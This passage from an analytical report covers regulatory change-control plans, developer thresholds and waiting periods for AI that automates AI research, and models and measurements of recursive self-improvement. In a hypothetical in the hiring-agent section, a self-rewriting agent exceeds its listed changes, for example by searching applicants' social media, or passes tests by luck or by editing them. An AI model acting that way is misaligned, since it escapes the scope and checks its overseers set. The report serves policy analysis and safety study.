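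The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes consistent with it need neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval, as MedPath reports. (These are the usual applications for moderate-risk and high-risk devices.)

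An FDA discussion paper from 2019, which led to this guidance, gives the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If a retrained version passes the planned tests, the maker can release it. Suppose the maker then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. This may be a more valuable improvement, but the plan did not include it, so the maker needs a new review.

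The FDA guidance covers both automatic and manual software updates, and the AI Act's definition of substantial modification applies to any change, regardless of who or what made it. Who made the change does affect responsibility under the Act, because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) therefore discusses substantial modification together with the chain of companies behind a product.

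### A retuned classifier and a self-rewriting agent

Suppose a company sells a classifier that sorts job applications. Its documentation says that a tuning program will retrain the classifier each month and set its cut-off score between 0.5 and 0.7. Each new version must reach 85% accuracy on fresh applications, and its rate of wrong rejections may differ between men and women by at most two percentage points. If the program moves the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.62 and the new version passes, the change falls within Article 43(4).

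If the documentation didn't mention retuning, the same change would be unplanned, and it would count as substantial if it affected compliance, for example by causing many more qualified women to be rejected. This would be true whether the tuning program or an engineer had chosen 0.62.

Now suppose the company replaces the classifier with an agent that rewrites its own harness. The company could easily document some rewrites in advance, such as shortening prompts or changing how many times the agent reads an application, and could test the range of likely results. But such agents are useful partly because they make changes nobody listed. The agent might start looking up applicants on social media, which would raise new questions about data and fairness.

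The company could try to cover every change by writing that the agent may edit any file as long as each version passes the tests. This wording describes the tests but not the changes, so it fits poorly with an FDA plan, which must describe the intended modifications. It probably would not satisfy Article 43(4), which also refers to changes determined in advance.

As with repeated validation, an agent that can keep trying may pass a fixed test by luck. A plan for a self-rewriting agent would therefore need fresh test data and a limit on attempts, or a standard that gets stricter as attempts add up. It would also have to prevent the agent from editing the tests, as the Hyperagents experiments did.

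Both sets of rules cover products, so they usually would not apply to a company that used AIDE² to improve its own research code. The company would not be selling a medical device or a hiring program, and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development. Developers set most of the rules for that kind of use.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Three leading developers have published policies that set thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The Google DeepMind wording in the table comes from the September 2025 version of its framework.

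| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
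| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI, at a comparable cost | Still stronger security, and a review of the safety case |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automated research | A published risk report, with outside review if important parts are missing; delay in some circumstances |

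A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews from public releases to large-scale internal use, where a model that speeds up research could pose a risk even before its release.

None of these thresholds depends on whether a system edits its own code or weights. A model could cross all of them with fixed weights and a fixed harness if it did the work of the people who build its successor. An agent that remained a mediocre researcher would not cross any of them, even if it rewrote its harness every day.

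Anthropic gives the most detailed account of how to measure acceleration. It looks for as much progress in overall AI capabilities in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective" computing. Doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because research output may not grow in proportion to input.

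Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the required rate, but it doesn't show whether the other conditions hold.

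Version 3.4 further restricted the threshold by excluding cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have halved because computing power had become harder to buy, and AI doubled what was left, the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though half of the progress would depend on AI, because the trend might continue without speeding up. This restriction is sensible if runaway acceleration is the only concern, but a company that relied on AI for half its progress would also be exposed to sabotage by the AI, which Anthropic covers under a separate threshold.

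Companies set quite different thresholds for how much AI must speed up progress. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress and OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup, so a tripling would exceed the first and fall well short of the second. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds as its models approached them. Until February 2026, its policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach it, but that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and kept only the higher threshold. In the current text, it acknowledges that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

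### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2026 version drops that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

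Anthropic now commits to delays in two situations once it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor close behind has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy permits a pause but does not require one in the situation Anthropic considers likely, a close race against at least one careless rival.

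OpenAI's Critical threshold has a firmer consequence on paper. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, or how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's narrower superhuman systems. The article also found that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 report that no outside group had evaluated. OpenAI has used the Critical label in another category, announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That standard is more cautious than waiting for proof, and applying it to research as well would make a large difference.

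*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, similarly criticises Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement, but welcomes the new "tracked" levels, which are meant to help the company spot risks earlier. Self-assessment is also normal under the AI Act, but the provider checks its system against legal requirements it didn't write.

### A waiting period between models

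In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that would not require identifying a threshold for full automation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes routine data-filtering code to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding, and wants a principled way to decide where to draw a line.

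A proposed rule would make a company that develops a model with "significantly greater capabilities" wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial during which it will not apply a new model that advances the frontier to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

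A company can measure 60 days more easily than a doubling of progress, but to apply the rule, someone still has to decide when a model is significantly more capable and which work counts as capabilities research rather than, for example, making a product run faster. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait.

Harness improvements are another gap. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, greatly raised a model's coding score without changing its weights. Anthropic's wait starts when it finishes training a model, so the policy as worded would not trigger the wait after a gain of this kind.

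Forecasters expect waiting periods to have a modest effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both analyses use a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

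Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks the 14-day trial is useful practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short and optimistically assumes that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Amodei argues that Anthropic may extend the period, and that even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on the next.

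### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks had made a similar charge in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports the suggestion that a researcher's widely publicised resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

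The objection has a reasonable economic basis, since audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford them more easily than a start-up can. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, which is consistent with either a shared worry or a shared interest.

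Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Companies that want protection from regulation often ask for a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and says complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both positions and agrees with them. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs.

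The objection is stronger against the audits than against the waiting period. During the waiting period, a start-up without a frontier model would have nothing to hold back, while the leading companies would have to keep their best new models out of their own research for two or three months at a time.

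## What automated tuning says about the pace of AI progress

The effect of a waiting period between models depends on how much each model would otherwise speed up work on the next. The idea that such speedups could lead to runaway progress goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) opens with this passage and criticizes the forecasts that grew out of it.

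Good's machine is already better than people at the whole job of design. A tuning program does a small part of that job, and the system it improves usually can't do even that part. For example, a better learning rate produces a better image classifier, but the classifier can't search for learning rates. To conclude from automated tuning that progress will accelerate, one must also assume that each improvement makes later ones easier to find, and that this effect outweighs the added difficulty as the easy ideas run out.

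### Forecasts for AutoML

In May 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's work on AutoML, its name for programs such as Zoph and Le's controller. He hoped that within three to five years it would let hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks for their own needs, a skill that only a few people with PhDs then had. In 2018, Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group, asked whether data and 100 times as much computing power could replace machine learning expertise.

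Cloud companies turned tuning and architecture search into products, and Hyperband and Bayesian optimisation became ordinary tools. But most of the huge number of developers who now build on neural networks start from a language model that another company trained, and never design a network.

The transformer, the design behind those models, appeared a month after Pichai's announcement, and people had designed it by hand. Much of the later progress came from making transformers bigger. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 the year before, with nearly the same design. Architecture search later improved the transformer. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google started a search from the standard, hand-designed version and found a variant, Primer, that matched its performance with about a third of the computation at a size of 1.9 billion weights.

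How much this history counts against automated tuning depends on where progress in algorithms comes from. *From AGI to ASI* splits recent growth in "effective" computing into three factors. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing by about 11, and algorithms account for about 45% of the doublings. The paper attributes the algorithmic gains largely to many small changes that add up, which is the kind of improvement automated search is good at finding.

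In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They estimate that the switch to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency that leading models gained between 2012 and 2023. If they are right, a program that tuned LSTMs perfectly would have missed most of those gains.

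Karpathy's autoresearch is a recent example of small changes adding up. According to Latent.Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), an agent made about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model and found about 20 that helped and could be combined. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, making training 1.12 times as fast. Ten rounds with the same gain would make it about three times as fast. That progress would be steady, and would accelerate only if later rounds came faster or brought larger gains.

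### The limit on automating one step

Suppose tuning takes a share f of research time and automation makes it s times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If tuning takes 10% of a research project's time and a program does it instantly, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A project that took 100 days now takes 90. Making tuning ten times as fast already gives a factor of 1.10, so a faster tuner would save little more time. Automation must remove half of the work to double the speed of research, and 90% of it for a tenfold speedup.

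This limit covers only the time people already spent on tuning. A program may also find better settings than they would have, or make it practical to try ideas they would have dropped. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler gives the example of gradients, which researchers once had to derive by hand for each kind of model. If that had taken 10% of their time, the formula would predict a 1.11-fold speedup when programs such as Theano took over the job. But people also began to train kinds of networks that few would have attempted before, and Drexler counts this among the causes of the deep learning boom.

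### When improvements feed back

The formula also treats automation as a single event. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and colleagues modelled what happens when AI does all the research on AI software and each improvement helps with the next. The central number is r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so research effort per month rises in proportion to software capability S. If C is the cumulative effort so far,

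dC/dt = S, and S = C^r.

Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows even when AI does all the work, because good ideas run out faster than the AI researchers improve. If r stayed at 2, capability would become infinite after about 20 months, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall. *From AGI to ASI* calls this kind of growth hyperbolic and predicts that limits will turn it into an S-shaped curve, but says it is unknown when those limits will start to matter for AI research.

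Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start of full automation, with a central estimate of about 1.2. They gave a 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 1, and their range includes values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from their model whether it would.

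Limited computing power makes the condition stricter, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies research output by only about 1.4 (the square root of 2). In general, research output is proportional to S^α, where α is the weight of thinking, and progress accelerates only if αr is above 1. With α at 0.5, r would have to be above 2. If r were 1.5, each doubling of S would take about 12% longer than the last.

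In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to training experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers therefore had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, a sign that computing power was scarce.

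Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. His model borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. The corresponding number for AI research is

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, review and the training of the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If a is 3, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, R is 1.2. If human reviewers can't keep up and χ falls to 0.3, R drops to 0.9.

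Davidson's simple model is a special case of this one. When capability is measured on a logarithmic scale, σ is 1/r and the feedback is α, so R equals αr.

Delay limits how fast gains can multiply, but it doesn't change whether R is above 1. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to return as a better research tool, a small lead can grow by at most half every six months, however much computing power the company buys. Buying more chips speeds up progress in this model without changing R. Burtsev therefore warns that fast progress doesn't prove there is a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop may at first look like ordinary progress.

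A self-amplifying period can also end. In one version of the model, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. If the feedback stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6, and falls to 0.5 when x reaches 0.8. A new scientific idea could move the limit, as the transformer arguably did.

A conventional tuner mainly raises the baseline speed of research and adds almost nothing to the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Tuning by a language model is different because the next model may be a better tuner. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which shows that such a loop exists and that its effect can be small.

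### Measurements inside OpenAI

Several organisations have tried to measure how far this feedback has gone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments, although they also had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

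OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users.

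Suppose research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks like these, and the agents needed no human time on the 46% they complete. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. The real gain from these agents is probably smaller, because people also have to describe tasks, check the results and do work they don't hand over.

The trend is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they now delegate harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures suggest. If they have learned which tasks not to delegate, the agents have improved less. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would separate these effects.

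OpenAI's November page, *Research acceleration* (2026), groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments, and a general capability index called OpenAI ECI. Of the three, the index is closest to what forecasters want to know, because more code and more experiments don't necessarily produce a better model. But the index alone can't separate the contribution of AI research agents from that of extra chips.

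### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to make that separation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

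Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 units a year, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

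METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available estimate of the speedup at a leading company, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It adds that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

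The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI research and development with no human intervention, and uses "AI R&D automation" for handing a growing share of research work to AI. By these definitions, OpenAI and Anthropic are automating research but have not reached recursive self-improvement, because people still set the priorities and judge the results. AISI thinks progress could either slow down or speed up, and warns that if it is fast, models could improve faster than people can measure what they can do and test safeguards.

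### Many tools improving one another

In Drexler's account, thousands of specialised tools each remove some friction from research, and people combine them into workflows. The tools range from AutoML to those that make new designs practical. Drexler thinks the usual picture of a single machine rewriting itself is out of date. Many of the tools are AI systems that the same research improves, so recursive improvement is already happening in this sense. Removing all the bottlenecks would transform research, even though removing any one of them brings only a small gain.

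OpenAI's figures fit this account well, because agents that are right 79% of the time on one kind of task and 25% on another look more like an uneven set of tools than a general researcher. The autoresearch result fits too, because a person chose the model, the goal and the files the agent could edit.

A distributed process can still be self-amplifying. Burtsev shows this by allowing improvements to spread between organisations. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and a gain at either one also has an effect of 0.4 on the other. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Drexler wouldn't necessarily object, since he expects research to be comprehensively automated eventually. His account explains the form of the process better than its speed.

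### The case for a closing loop

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's estimate implies something much more dramatic than doubled progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI has sped up research on algorithms much more than it has sped up the supply of chips. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of the usual ninefold. If computing power still grows threefold, as usual, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Research on algorithms depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labour must become 3², or nine, times as productive to triple the pace of research.

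Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. She then raises the labour estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure is very sensitive to the assumed weight of labour. If labour counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, a threefold speedup in algorithms requires labour to be only about five times as productive. If the weights are reversed, labour must be about 39 times as productive. Both figures are calculations, and a mistake in the benchmark estimate would affect both. Agreement with the staff's own reports adds little support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that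 it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its question framing and people's known difficulty in judging such gains.

A different survey gives a much lower figure. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its frontier coding agents. If a team of six with the agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The gap between 1.7 and 10 is large, even for a rough comparison. The survey concerns another company, its question was hypothetical, and losing four colleagues may hurt less than working more slowly. Cotra similarly argues that a tenfold speedup is worth more than ten times as many people.

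The strongest evidence for this side is that the measured acceleration exceeded what informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and the limit on automating one step shows why those last tasks matter most.

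### Doubts about returns and about the "self"

François Chollet, creator of the machine learning library Keras, made an influential sceptical argument in November 2017, at the height of interest in AutoML. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools and better-trained scientists, yet it needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep progress roughly steady. He expected AI research to meet the same diminishing returns, and argued that intelligence also depends on an environment and a culture that a machine can't improve by itself.

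Computer chips are a good test of the first point. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort therefore doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew at a similar rate, r was about 5. So r can be well above 1 even when steady progress requires rapidly growing effort. Chollet's observation shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder too quickly for AI researchers to keep up. The value for chips doesn't settle the question for AI software either.

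Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Training with automatic checks has made language models much better at code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, but they may not be improving at other research skills, such as choosing a question. Salvaggio compares a loop that takes in no outside information to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise. The falling accuracy of R-Zero's labels is a small example of this breakdown.

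Salvaggio's best evidence is a 2026 study in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The original researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could write the code for an experiment but did not change course when an approach was clearly failing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

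This is good evidence against a loop that runs without people. It bears less on METR's finding, because people at Anthropic still choose the questions and decide when to start over. If the "self" is the whole company, people supply the outside judgement that Salvaggio says the loop needs, and AI can speed up the rest of the work. AI can also produce more than routine results when the answers can be checked. *From AGI to ASI* mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system wrote in a single batch, many with machine-checked proofs.

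There is also reason to doubt the benchmarks that many forecasts extrapolate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The comparison uses the *task horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google.

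A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag by about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period, though, and changes in what researchers delegate also weaken this comparison.

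### Observations that would change a forecast

The most useful evidence would come from testing whether more capable models lead to better AI research. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same tasks and computing power, and compare the training methods they produce. A large advantage for the newest model would mean that they do. Repeating the experiment with each generation would show whether the advantage grows. The ignition test of AIDE² was a small attempt at such a comparison and found no clear difference.

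The pace of capability gains over the next year or two would also help show whether AI's contribution compounds. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, AI has brought a large gain that hasn't compounded much. A rise to four times the old rate without an unusual increase in computing power would be strong evidence for Cotra's view. Either conclusion has to account for growth in computing power, which in Burtsev's model can produce fast progress even when R is below 1.

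Forecasters should pay most attention to the tasks that agents do worst. An increase from 79% to 95% in monitoring training runs would change little, because people have already handed most of that work to agents. An increase from 25% to 80% for serving code would remove a bottleneck, as would a large drop in the number of human interventions on tasks that take several days.

Sceptics should change their minds if agents begin to choose productive research directions, or abandon failing ones, without being told to. The clearest sign would be an agent proposing a design that people adopt and that proves as important as the transformer. Those who expect a closed loop should move their forecasts later if agents keep improving on checkable tasks for another year or two but still choose research questions poorly.

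Experts have had trouble agreeing on such tests. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go, and it identifies evidence that could help resolve the dispute. Much of that evidence exists only inside AI companies. OpenAI has proposed that all of these companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic's redactions show how much a company may want to withhold even when it invites an outside assessment.
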